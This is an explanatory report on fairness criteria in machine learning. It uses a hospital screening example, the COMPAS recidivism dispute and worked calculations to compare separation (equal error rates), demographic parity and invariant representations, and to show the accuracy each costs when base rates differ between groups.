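# Class-conditional representation invariance and separation: what equal error rates cost when base rates differ

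## Base rates, error rates and the separation criterion

A predictive model satisfies separation if, among people with the same true outcome, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. If a model predicts who has a disease, separation requires that sick men and sick women receive the same spread of predicted risks, and that healthy men and healthy women do too. For a model that answers only yes or no, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions disadvantage some groups, have argued about separation and its rivals since the 2010s, and psychologists who designed school and employment tests argued about much the same conditions in the 1970s. Some engineers now try to build separation into the model's internal encoding of each person, so that every later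 use of the encoding satisfies it. The drawbacks of doing this depend heavily on base rates, meaning how common the outcome is in each group.

### A disease test and two groups

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen people for a disease. The model turns an input X, perhaps a chest X-ray or a row of laboratory results, into a representation Z, a list of numbers that keeps the information the model needs. From Z it computes a score R, the predicted risk, between 0 and 1. The hospital picks a threshold and refers anyone who scores at or above it for further tests. The decision Ŷ is 1 for people it refers and 0 for everyone else. The true outcome Y is 1 for people who have the disease and 0 for people who do not. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) analyse models with this structure in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. In their set-up, no step takes the person's group,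 A, as an input, though it may be possible to infer A from the X-ray.

The hospital serves two groups of 1,000 people. In group 1, 10% have the disease; in group 2, 50% do. These shares are the base rates, or prevalences, π₁ = 0.1 and π₂ = 0.5. Say the screening turns out like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, referred (true positives) | 80 | 400 |
| Sick, not referred (false negatives) | 20 | 100 |
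| Healthy, referred (false positives) | 90 | 50 |
| Healthy, not referred (true negatives) | 810 | 450 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of sick people whom the model refers. It is 80% in both groups, with 80 of 100 referred in group 1 and 400 of 500 in group 2. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of sick people whom the model does not refer, which is 20% in both. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom the model refers, which is 10% in both (90 of 900 and 50 of 500). Each rate divides by the number of people with a given true outcome, so it does not depend on the base rate. If twice as many people in group 1 fell ill and the model handled the new patients as it handled the old ones, the TPR would still be 80%.

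The fraction of referred people who are sick, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate. In group 1, 80 of the 170 people the model refers are sick, or 47%. In group 2, 400 of 450 are sick, or 89%. A doctor seeing a referred patient wants to know the predictive value, while a healthy person worried about a needless biopsy wants to know the FPR. Much of the disagreement over fair prediction comes from people answering one of these questions when someone has asked the other.

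### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to essentially three. Each is a statement about the score R, the group A and the outcome Y. The sign ⟂ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

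Independence, R ⟂ A, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no referral decision, this means equal referral rates, usually called demographic parity. The hospital fails this criterion because it refers 17% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. To pass, it would have to refer more healthy people in group 1, leave more sick people in group 2 without a referral, or both.

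Separation, R ⟂ A | Y, requires that among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group, so P(R = r | Y = y, A = a) must not depend on a for either value of y. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ, this means that two rates must be equal across groups: the true positive rate (TPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), and the false positive rate (FPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). A decision that meets this condition satisfies equalized odds, as the hospital's referrals do exactly.

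Sufficiency, Y ⟂ A | R, reverses the roles of score and outcome: among people with the same score, the same fraction must have the disease in every group. The referrals badly violate this condition. Among people the model refers, 47% have the disease in group 1 and 89% in group 2; among those it does not refer, 2% and 18% do. Calibration by group is slightly stronger than sufficiency. It requires that among members of any group to whom the model gives risk r, a fraction r have the disease, or P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. A sufficient score can be made calibrated by relabelling the scores in the same way for all groups.

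Separation can refer to a decision or to a score, and the two are often confused. Separation of a decision is the weaker property. Suppose the hospital adds accurate risk scores to its table, so that people it refers get a score of 0.47 in group 1 and 0.89 in group 2, and the rest get 0.02 and 0.18, respectively. A threshold of 0.3 reproduces the same referrals, so the decisions still satisfy equalized odds, and the scores are calibrated by group. But the average score among sick people is now 0.38 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2, so the score does not satisfy separation. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), gives an example of this kind and adds that such a coincidence at one threshold is unlikely in practice. Conversely, if a score satisfies separation, so does every decision made by applying one common threshold to it.

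### The COMPAS dispute

Error rates became a public issue in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to rate defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts give these percentages:

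| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| FPR (higher risk, among those who did not reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| FNR (low risk, among those who did) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica took the gaps in FPR and FNR as evidence of racial bias. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) summarises the reply as a claim that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. A score from 1 to 10 is not a probability, so in the terms above this is a claim of sufficiency rather than calibration. Northpointe described the unequal error rates as a natural consequence of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions. ProPublica accepted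 the arithmetic but held that it was not the whole story. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that such a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

Error rates among people with the same outcome are easy to confuse with error rates among people with the same label. ProPublica's answer described the 45% as the share of higher-risk black defendants whom the tool had misclassified. The figure is the share of black defendants labelled higher risk among those who did not reoffend. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so using the rate ProPublica described would reverse which group has the higher error rate.

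According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%. With a corrected cutoff, the rate is 36.2%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the FPR and FNR, for the reason shown in the hospital's table. ProPublica's main complaint therefore still held.

Neither side's calculations were badly wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan soon proved that when base rates differ, only a score that predicts outcomes perfectly can be calibrated within each group and also satisfy separation, so anyone who wants both has to relax one of them.

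### Fifty years of the same condition

Test theorists had reached this point long before. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which brought employment and admissions tests under scrutiny. The psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if predictions from a common regression line are consistently too low for its members. This idea is close to sufficiency. Critics objected that it ignored false positives and false negatives, whose rates differ when base rates do.

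In 1971 Darlington restated the competing proposals as conditions on correlations. One of them was ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY, where A is group, R is test score and Y is ability. Under this condition, group and score are correlated only through ability, so no correlation between them remains once ability is held fixed. Separation rests on much the same idea, though Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the two conditions coincide only when all the variables are jointly normal. Cole proposed equal true-positive rates in 1973. A 1976 article by Petersen and Novick included the exact equivalent of equalized odds, which requires both equal true-positive rates and equal true-negative rates. They included it to map the possibilities and did not recommend it.

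Darlington also showed that Cleary's criterion conflicted with a rival criterion unless the test predicted perfectly or the outcome was uncorrelated with group. The theorem that followed the COMPAS dispute has essentially the same two exceptions. Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Decades later, Cole judged the results disappointing because nobody had found a generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair.

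One lasting offshoot came in 1979, when Scheuneman applied the conditional idea to single test questions. By this definition, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Test designers still screen questions this way, applying the condition to each question before they combine the answers into a score.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the modern name, equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They proposed it as a replacement for demographic parity, which they thought had two flaws. An employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the hiring rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction, and it allows a decision to vary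 with group only through the true outcome. They also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate, because they thought it mattered most, in lending for example, that people who would repay a loan get one.

Separation is appealing largely because a decision-maker who must equalise error rates cannot leave a poorly measured group to absorb the errors, and so has a reason to collect better data about that group. Barocas and colleagues make a similar case in *Classification*, but caution that it assumes the recorded outcome is a decent measure of what people deserve. An arrest record, for example, may not be a decent measure of this.

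### From decisions to representations

Hardt and colleagues repaired a finished predictor by adjusting its outputs for each group. This suits an organisation that controls the final decision, but often no single organisation controls every step from data to decision. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that sells data about people to a second company, which uses it to make predictions and sells those to advertisers. The data owner cannot supervise the buyer's models. Some buyers will care only about accuracy, and a few may want to discriminate. The owner can still choose the form in which it releases the data.

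Deleting the column that records race or sex does not solve the owner's problem, because other features can predict it. Sex can be predicted from photographs of the retina, and Parikh and colleagues cite studies in which patients' demographic group can be predicted from the internal representations of medical imaging models, although nobody trained the models to detect it. The owner therefore needs an encoding that removes the differences between groups and keeps other useful information. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced this approach in *Learning Fair Representations* and promoted the encoding as reusable for other classification tasks. Madras and colleagues argue for designing against the worst buyer, because if a buyer who is trying to discriminate can do little harm with the representation, an indifferent buyer will do no more.

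Zemel and colleagues aimed for what Parikh and colleagues call marginal invariance, Z ⟂ A, where the representation has the same distribution in every group. This leads to demographic parity, which has the drawbacks Hardt and colleagues listed. The counterpart for error rates is class-conditional invariance, Z ⟂ A | Y. In the hospital's case, sick people's encodings would have the same distribution in both groups, and so would healthy people's, but the groups' overall distributions could still differ because one group contains more sick people. Any score or decision computed from Z alone then satisfies separation. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that when separation holds only approximately, later processing cannot increase the departure from it.

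The argument has become more pressing because developers now build on pretrained models. They take embeddings, the representations a large model has learned from huge datasets, and train small classifiers on them for purposes the large model's makers never considered. *FairNVT* (2026) starts from the observation that a classifier can pass its fairness checks while the embeddings beneath it still carry group information, which may cause trouble when the embeddings are reused. *KINDER* (2026) adds that a constraint tuned to one task may not transfer to another. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) makes the most confident claim, that a producer who has made the representation fair can release it to anyone "without concern". *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) is more cautious, because someone with a stronger model than the producer's may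 recover group information the producer believed was gone.

Reuse is also a weaker argument for class-conditional invariance than for marginal invariance. Marginal invariance does not refer to Y, so it carries over to any later task, and in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) the data producer does not need to know which labels the data user will predict. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), which seeks a guarantee across all downstream tasks and models, also uses demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance is defined for one particular outcome. If the hospital aligns its encodings among people with and without this disease, and a second team uses them to predict who will miss an appointment, the definition does not guarantee that the second model's error rates will be equal. Madras and colleagues do report fair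 predictions on new tasks, but as an experimental result.

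## What a class-conditionally invariant representation guarantees

Class-conditional invariance guarantees equal error rates for any referral rule that uses only the encodings. The proof depends on three conditions, and a hospital could break any of them without noticing.

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that Z takes only three values, which correspond to a clear, a doubtful and an abnormal X-ray. Among people with the same outcome, each value is equally common in groups 1 and 2:

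| | Clear | Doubtful | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people, either group | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Healthy people, either group | 90% | 8% | 2% |

If the hospital refers everyone with a doubtful or abnormal X-ray, it refers 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in each group, the same rates as in the original screening example.

### From the representation to the decision

Class-conditional invariance, Z ⟂ A | Y, means that for every set B of possible representations, and for both outcomes y,

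P(Z ∈ B | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Z ∈ B | Y = y, A = 2).

The model computes the score as R = h(Z), where h is a fixed function that engineers call the head. Take any set C of scores, and let B be the set of representations that h turns into a score in C. The score lies in C exactly when the representation lies in B, so

P(R ∈ C | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z ∈ B | Y = y, A = a).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups by invariance, so the left-hand side is too. Since this holds for every C, the score satisfies separation, R ⟂ A | Y.

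The same argument applies to the decision. If C is the set of all scores at or above the referral threshold, then for each outcome y, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same in both groups, which is equalized odds.

The proof doesn't depend on what h does, so the result covers any head someone later trains on Z, even one trained badly or maliciously. It also covers randomized heads, as long as the randomness is independent of group.

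The guarantee makes false negative and false positive rates equal across groups but does not limit how high they are. An encoding that gives every patient the same value is perfectly invariant but useless. The groups' overall error rates can also differ. A group's overall error rate is π_a × FNR + (1 − π_a) × FPR, so it depends on the base rate π_a even when both groups have the same FNR and FPR. The hospital misclassifies 11% of group 1 and 15% of group 2. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, show that under equalized odds this gap is always |π₁ − π₂| × |FPR − FNR|, which here is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points.

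### Three ways to lose the guarantee

The first condition is that no step after Z uses the patient's group. An engineer might have a good reason to break it. Because the disease is more common in group 2, a doubtful X-ray means a 29% chance of disease in group 1 and a 79% chance in group 2. Suppose the engineer gives the head access to group so that it can output these risks, and the hospital refers anyone whose risk is above 50%. It now refers patients with abnormal X-rays in both groups, but patients with doubtful ones only in group 2. The TPR is 50% in group 1 and 80% in group 2, and the FPR is 2% and 10%, even though Z is as invariant as before. Other inputs, such as a postcode or a doctor's own impression of the patient, can also make the error rates unequal if they differ between groups among people with the same outcome.

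The second condition is a single threshold for everyone. Suppose group 1 mostly attends a clinic with a long waiting list, which refers only abnormal X-rays, while group 2 attends a clinic that also refers doubtful ones. If each group attended only its own clinic, the error rates would again be 50% and 2% for group 1 and 80% and 10% for group 2, even though neither clinic considers anyone's group.

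Third, the invariance must be exact. If it is only approximate, the guarantee weakens gradually. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose sick people in group 1 have clear, doubtful and abnormal X-rays in the proportions 26%, 30% and 44%, while group 2 keeps its original 20%, 30% and 50%. The distance is then 6 percentage points, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no yes-or-no rule computed from Z can have a larger gap in TPR. The hospital's present rule has a gap of this size, with a TPR of 74% in group 1 and 80% in group 2.

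In practice the hospital would have to estimate this distance for encodings with hundreds of dimensions, which is hard. Parikh and colleagues tested the alignment methods they trained with probes, which are separate classifiers that try to recover the group from Z. By this test, none of the methods reached exact invariance.

Exact invariance can also disappear after deployment. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that invariance is a property of a model applied to a particular dataset. If sick people in group 1 start coming to the hospital earlier in their illness, more of them will have clear X-rays, and their encodings will no longer match those of sick people in group 2. A change in prevalence alone does not break class-conditional invariance.

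### How much stronger invariance is than equal error rates

The proof passed through three properties, and each implies the one below it:

| Requirement | What must match among people with the same outcome | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant representation | The whole distribution of Z | Every score and decision computed from Z alone |
| Separated score | The whole distribution of R, or equivalently the error rates at every threshold | Every decision computed from that score alone |
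| Separated decision | The TPR and FPR at one threshold | That decision |

None of the implications can be reversed. The hospital's calibrated risk scores are a counterexample for the bottom two rows. They gave equalized odds at a threshold of 0.3, but if the hospital runs short of staff and raises the threshold to 0.5, it refers nobody in group 1 and still refers 80% of sick people in group 2.

An auditor can rule this out by checking nine thresholds if the score has ten possible values, as COMPAS does. If the score can take infinitely many values, no finite number of thresholds is enough, because the groups' scores can differ between two neighbouring thresholds without affecting any rate the auditor has measured. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that no finite list of such checks can rule out a difference between the groups.

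A separated score does not require an invariant representation either. Suppose Z also contains a number that records the amount of breast tissue in the image, and the head doesn't use it. The score can satisfy separation even though the sex of most patients can be inferred from Z. Whenever the features contain information beyond the score and the outcome, Matsui Smola and Smola can construct two groups whose features differ but whose base rates are equal and whose error rates are equal at every threshold. Within each combination of score and outcome, they make some kinds of patient more common and others rarer, while keeping the total fixed.

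Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance may be overly restrictive, since a hospital can equalise its error rates without it. This seems right for a hospital that controls the only decision made from the score. It is less convincing for a data owner who releases Z to buyers it cannot supervise. If some set of encodings is more common among sick people in one group than among sick people in the other, a buyer can select exactly the people whose encodings are in that set, and the TPRs will differ. Z therefore has to be class-conditionally invariant for every possible decision from it to satisfy equalized odds.

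The stronger requirement can also affect how the model treats individuals. Suppose sick people in group 2 tend to have more severe disease. The label does not include severity, so invariance still requires sick people's encodings to have the same distribution in both groups. If the encodings keep any information about severity, a moderately ill patient in group 1 may have to share an encoding with a severely ill patient in group 2. Petersen and colleagues argue that matching distributions this way can force a model to treat similar patients differently because of their group, which is close to what many people wanted invariance to prevent.

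### Marginal invariance puts a floor under the errors

Marginal invariance, Z ⟂ A, implies demographic parity by the same proof with "given Y" removed throughout. The hospital must therefore refer the same share of each group, even if the groups have different rates of sickness.

Call the common referral rate s, and let e_a be the overall error rate in group a. If s is greater than π_a, the hospital refers more people than are sick, so at least s − π_a of the group are healthy people it refers by mistake. If s is smaller, it misses at least π_a − s. Either way, e_a ≥ |s − π_a|. Adding the two groups gives

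e₁ + e₂ ≥ |s − π₁| + |s − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|.

Zhao and Gordon, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound. With base rates of 10% and 50%, the two error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. The choice of s determines which group bears the errors:

| Referral rate in both groups | Lowest possible error, group 1 | Lowest possible error, group 2 |
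|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |

Even a test with perfect information would make these errors. For example, at a referral rate of 30%, the hospital must refer 300 people in group 1, where only 100 are sick, and 300 in group 2, where 500 are sick.

The bound weights the groups equally regardless of size, and Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error rate can conceal the problem. If group 2 made up 5% of patients and the hospital referred 10% of everyone, the overall error rate could be as low as 2% while the hospital misclassified 40% of group 2. Approximate marginal invariance lowers the bound by at most the total variation distance between the groups' encodings. If that distance is 10 percentage points, the two groups' error rates still sum to at least 30 percentage points.

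### Why class-conditional invariance has no such floor

Class-conditional invariance lets the hospital refer more people in the group where more people are sick. Exactly how many more follows from the law of total probability. Among sick people it refers a share TPR, and among healthy people a share FPR, so its referral rate in group a is

s_a = π_a × TPR + (1 − π_a) × FPR = FPR + π_a × (TPR − FPR).

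Under separation, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's referral rate from the other's therefore leaves

|s₁ − s₂| = |π₁ − π₂| × |TPR − FPR|.

The hospital's gap in referral rates is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which matches its rates of 17% and 45%. This gap cannot exceed the gap in base rates. If the decision is better than chance, the gap in referral rates grows as the decision improves.

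The lower bound on the errors came from requiring equal referral rates. When referral rates may differ, the same argument gives only e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| − |s₁ − s₂|. Zhao and colleagues write that this bound vanishes under class-conditional invariance, which is slightly too strong for an imperfect decision. Substituting the identity into the bound gives |π₁ − π₂| × (1 − |TPR − FPR|), which is zero when the decision is perfect. For the hospital, the bound is 12 percentage points and the actual errors sum to 26. Zhao and colleagues' main point still holds, because base rates alone no longer rule out a decision without errors.

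Hardt and colleagues' point about perfect decisions therefore applies to representations too. If the X-ray reveals the disease with certainty and the model sets Z = Y, class-conditional invariance holds, but marginal invariance fails because Z equals 1 for 10% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. When prediction is imperfect, as it is with real X-rays, class-conditional invariance can reduce accuracy too.

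The identity also means that an informative, class-conditionally invariant Z still carries some information about group. If the two groups are equally large, guessing that referred patients belong to group 2 and the rest to group 1 is right 64% of the time. Z carries this information only through the outcome, so no guess based on Z can be right more often than a guess based on the true outcome, which is right 70% of the time. A probe that recovers group from Z more than half the time therefore doesn't show that class-conditional invariance fails. To test for that, the probe has to be run separately among sick people and among healthy people.

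A larger set of labels carries more information about group. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups with randomly chosen disease prevalences and predicted group from the true labels alone. Their predictions became more accurate as they added diseases. A model that diagnoses many conditions well will therefore tend to reveal group, even if it has learned nothing about group beyond the diagnoses.

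### Requiring both invariances at once

Someone might still want both properties: equal error rates because mistakes should not fall more heavily on one group, and equal referral rates because the groups should have equal access. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of its experienced workers, 33% would repay on time, and of its young workers, 10%. The bank can operate in three ways:

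| | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Preselected, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Equal selection rates | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
| Both | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |

In the last row, the bank preselects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which is no better than choosing at random. The identity implies that TPR − FPR is zero whenever the groups have equal selection rates but different base rates.

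Matsui Smola and Smola prove the corresponding result for representations. Their proof represents distributions as vectors, but the main step needs only the law of total probability. For any set B of representations, write q₁ for the probability that a sick person's encoding lies in B, and q₀ for the probability that a healthy person's does. By class-conditional invariance, these are the same in both groups, so

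P(Z ∈ B | A = a) = q₀ + π_a × (q₁ − q₀).

Marginal invariance requires this to be the same for both groups, so (π₁ − π₂) × (q₁ − q₀) = 0. If the base rates differ, q₁ must equal q₀. This holds for every set B, so sick and healthy people have the same distribution of encodings, and no model can use Z to tell them apart.

The result depends on the outcome having only two values. The incompatibility can fail when there are more, although Parikh and colleagues extend it to that case. Suppose half of each group is healthy, while 40% of group 1 has mild disease and 10% has severe disease, and 10% of group 2 has mild disease and 40% has severe disease. If Z records only whether a person is sick, it has the same distribution in both groups, overall and for each of the three outcomes, and it is still useful.

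Matsui Smola and Smola say that their theorem "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". They use "fair" to mean having both invariances. The theorem shows that when an outcome has unequal base rates, a data owner cannot guarantee that every model built on a useful Z will have both equal error rates and equal selection rates. It gives no reason to reject class-conditional invariance by itself, which even a perfect predictor satisfies.

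They also give a bound for when neither invariance is exact. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least |π₁ − π₂| × |TPR − FPR|, with TPR and FPR taken from either group. If the hospital limited the referral gap to 10 percentage points and the error-rate gaps to 5, TPR − FPR could be at most 37.5 points in either group, compared with 70 now.

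The same calculation for ProPublica's COMPAS figures gives a much smaller minimum total, about 3.5 points, because the base rates differ by only 12 points and the tool predicted poorly. The actual total was about 45 points, so the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates accounts for very little of the disparity ProPublica found.

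## Calculating the accuracy lost when only prevalence differs

When base rates differ, an accurate model refers people on less evidence of disease if they come from the group where the disease is more common. Separation rules this out because it requires the same error rates in both groups. To calculate how much accuracy is lost, we can assume that sick people look the same to the model in both groups, and that healthy people do too. Real groups rarely fit this assumption exactly, but it isolates the effect of prevalence.

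### How base rates move the cut-off

Let p(z | Y = y) be the density of the representation among people with outcome y, which is the same in both groups. The likelihood ratio

L(z) = p(z | Y = 1) / p(z | Y = 0)

measures how strongly a representation points to disease. If L(z) is 4, sick people are four times as likely as healthy people to have this representation. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a member of group a with representation z is sick are

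P(Y = 1 | z, a) / P(Y = 0 | z, a) = L(z) × π_a / (1 − π_a).

The likelihood ratio L is the same for everyone with the same X-ray. The base-rate odds, π_a / (1 − π_a), depend only on the group. The hospital makes the fewest errors by referring anyone who is more likely to be sick than healthy, meaning anyone whose odds of being sick, L × π_a / (1 − π_a), are above 1. The most accurate cut-off on L is therefore (1 − π_a) / π_a, which is 9 in group 1, where the base rate is 10%, and 1 in group 2, where it is 50%.

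Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University derive the same rule for any risk threshold t: refer when L(z) times the base-rate odds is at least t / (1 − t). A hospital that considers a missed case worse than a needless referral would set t below 0.5. Both cut-offs on L would then fall by the same factor, so group 1's cut-off would still be nine times group 2's.

Clear, doubtful and abnormal X-rays have likelihood ratios of 0.22, 3.75 and 25, so only the doubtful ones fall between the two cut-offs. If the hospital refers doubtful cases only in group 2, it misclassifies 6.8% of group 1 and 15% of group 2. If it must treat doubtful cases the same way in both groups, it does best by referring them all, which gives the original error rates of 11% and 15%. With equal-sized groups, separation lowers average accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and the entire loss is in group 1.

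Holding everyone to a single standard can mean using one threshold on risk or one cut-off on the evidence, and the two conflict when prevalence differs. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, looked for the pretrial detention rule that does most for public safety. They found that without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies one risk threshold to all defendants, while under several fairness constraints it needs a different threshold for each race. A single risk threshold, which accuracy also calls for, means different cut-offs on the evidence, because someone from a low-prevalence group needs stronger evidence to reach the same risk. When only prevalence differs, separation instead leads to one cut-off on the evidence and different thresholds on risk.

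### Two groups and one normal feature

Three kinds of X-ray are too few to show how the accuracy loss is usually distributed. This example instead uses a single number z, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has a mean of +1 among sick people and −1 among healthy people. The groups are the same size, with base rates of 10% and 50% as before. The example and its figures are original to this report, and anyone can check the figures with a normal distribution table.

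Dividing one normal density by the other gives L(z) = e^(2z). The most accurate cut-off on z is therefore ½ × ln((1 − π_a) / π_a), which is 1.10 in group 1 and 0 in group 2.

Under separation, the hospital has to choose one TPR and one FPR for both groups. The mean error over the two equal-sized groups is then

½ × [0.1 × FNR + 0.9 × FPR] + ½ × [0.5 × FNR + 0.5 × FPR] = 0.3 × FNR + 0.7 × FPR.

This is the error rate in a single population with a prevalence of 30%, so the best common cut-off on L is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, which corresponds to a cut-off on z of 0.42. No other separated rule has a lower error rate, even if it uses the patient's group or makes random choices. This is because the same combinations of TPR and FPR are possible in both groups, and the hospital must pick one for everyone.

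| | Group 1, own cut-off | Group 1, common cut-off | Group 2, own cut-off | Group 2, common cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on z | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| FPR | 1.8% | 7.7% | 15.9% | 7.7% |
| FNR | 53.9% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 28.2% |
| Error rate | 7.0% | 9.8% | 15.9% | 18.0% |

The mean error rises from 11.4% to 13.9%, an increase of 2.4 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates, or about 24 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients. The error rate rises by 2.8 points in group 1 and by 2.1 points in group 2. The shared cut-off is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. The hospital now refers people in group 1 once their true risk passes 21%, but people in group 2 only once it passes 70%.

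Some patients do gain. The counts for 1,000 people in each group show who they are:

| | Group 1, own cut-off | Group 1, common cut-off | Group 2, own cut-off | Group 2, common cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, not referred | 54 | 28 | 79 | 141 |
| Healthy, referred | 16 | 70 | 79 | 39 |

Separation is better for sick people in group 1 and healthy people in group 2. It is worse for healthy people in group 1 and, more seriously, for sick people in group 2, of whom the hospital misses 62 more. But the most accurate rule misses 54% of sick people in group 1, which few doctors would accept in a screening programme. That rule comes out best when every mistake counts equally, because healthy people in group 1 outnumber sick people by nine to one.

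Separation still does harm when the mistakes are weighted differently. If the hospital regards a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless referral, all three cut-offs on z fall by 1.10, and separation raises the total harm by 22%. With equal weights, it raises the number of mistakes by 21%.

The relative size of the groups matters more. If group 2 made up only 10% of patients, the overall prevalence would be 14%, and the best common cut-off would rise to 0.91, close to the one that suits group 1. The average loss of accuracy would fall to 1.0 percentage point, but the error rate would rise from 15.9% to 24.6% in group 2 and only from 7.0% to 7.2% in group 1. Anyone who judges the loss by overall accuracy could easily miss the increase in group 2, because the best common cut-off mainly suits the majority.

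### What makes the cost large or small

With two groups of equal size and an overall prevalence of 30%, each doubling of the gap in base rates roughly quadruples the accuracy lost to separation. The loss is 0.1 percentage points when the base rates are 25% and 35%, 0.6 points when they are 20% and 40%, and 2.4 points when they are 10% and 50%.

This happens because people just on either side of a group's best cut-off are about as likely to be sick as healthy, so moving the cut-off slightly hardly changes the number of mistakes. As the common cut-off moves further from the group's best one, it changes the decision for more people, and their odds of being sick are further from even. A hospital whose groups differ in prevalence by a few points therefore loses little accuracy from separation.

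The quality of the feature has a less obvious effect. The table keeps base rates at 10% and 50%, varies the distance between the sick and healthy distributions, and gives the resulting AUROC, which is the chance that the feature ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one from the same group. The accuracy losses are calculated from unrounded figures.

| AUROC within each group | Mean error, own cut-offs | Mean error, common cut-off | Cost in points |
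|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 0.76 | 20.4% | 25.3% | 4.9 |
| 0.92 | 11.4% | 13.9% | 2.4 |
| 0.998 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.3 |

Separation loses little accuracy when the feature is nearly perfect, because the evidence outweighs the base rate for almost everyone. This gives a hospital another reason to invest in better tests. Separation also loses no accuracy here when the feature is useless, but only because the hospital would refer nobody in either group anyway. If the base rates were 10% and 90%, a hospital with no feature at all could refer everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1, and would be wrong 10% of the time. Under separation it would be wrong 50% of the time, a loss of 40 percentage points that comes entirely from no longer using group as a predictor.

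In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) show more generally that, for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends on how the probability of the outcome, given a person's features, aligns with the probability of belonging to each group. Their optimal classifier still applies a threshold to predicted risk, but the threshold varies from person to person. The hospital's thresholds of 21% and 70% are a simple case, with only two values because the group is known.

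Suppose two groups have base rates of 39% and 51%, as in ProPublica's COMPAS data, and a normal feature has an AUROC of 0.70. If the groups are the same size, separation would lower accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. This figure assumes an idealised feature, and losses measured on real data also reflect differences within each outcome class and imperfect training.

### Which model to compare with

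Requiring equal error rates lowers accuracy by 2.4 points compared with a model that uses each patient's group, but does not lower it compared with a model that uses only z.

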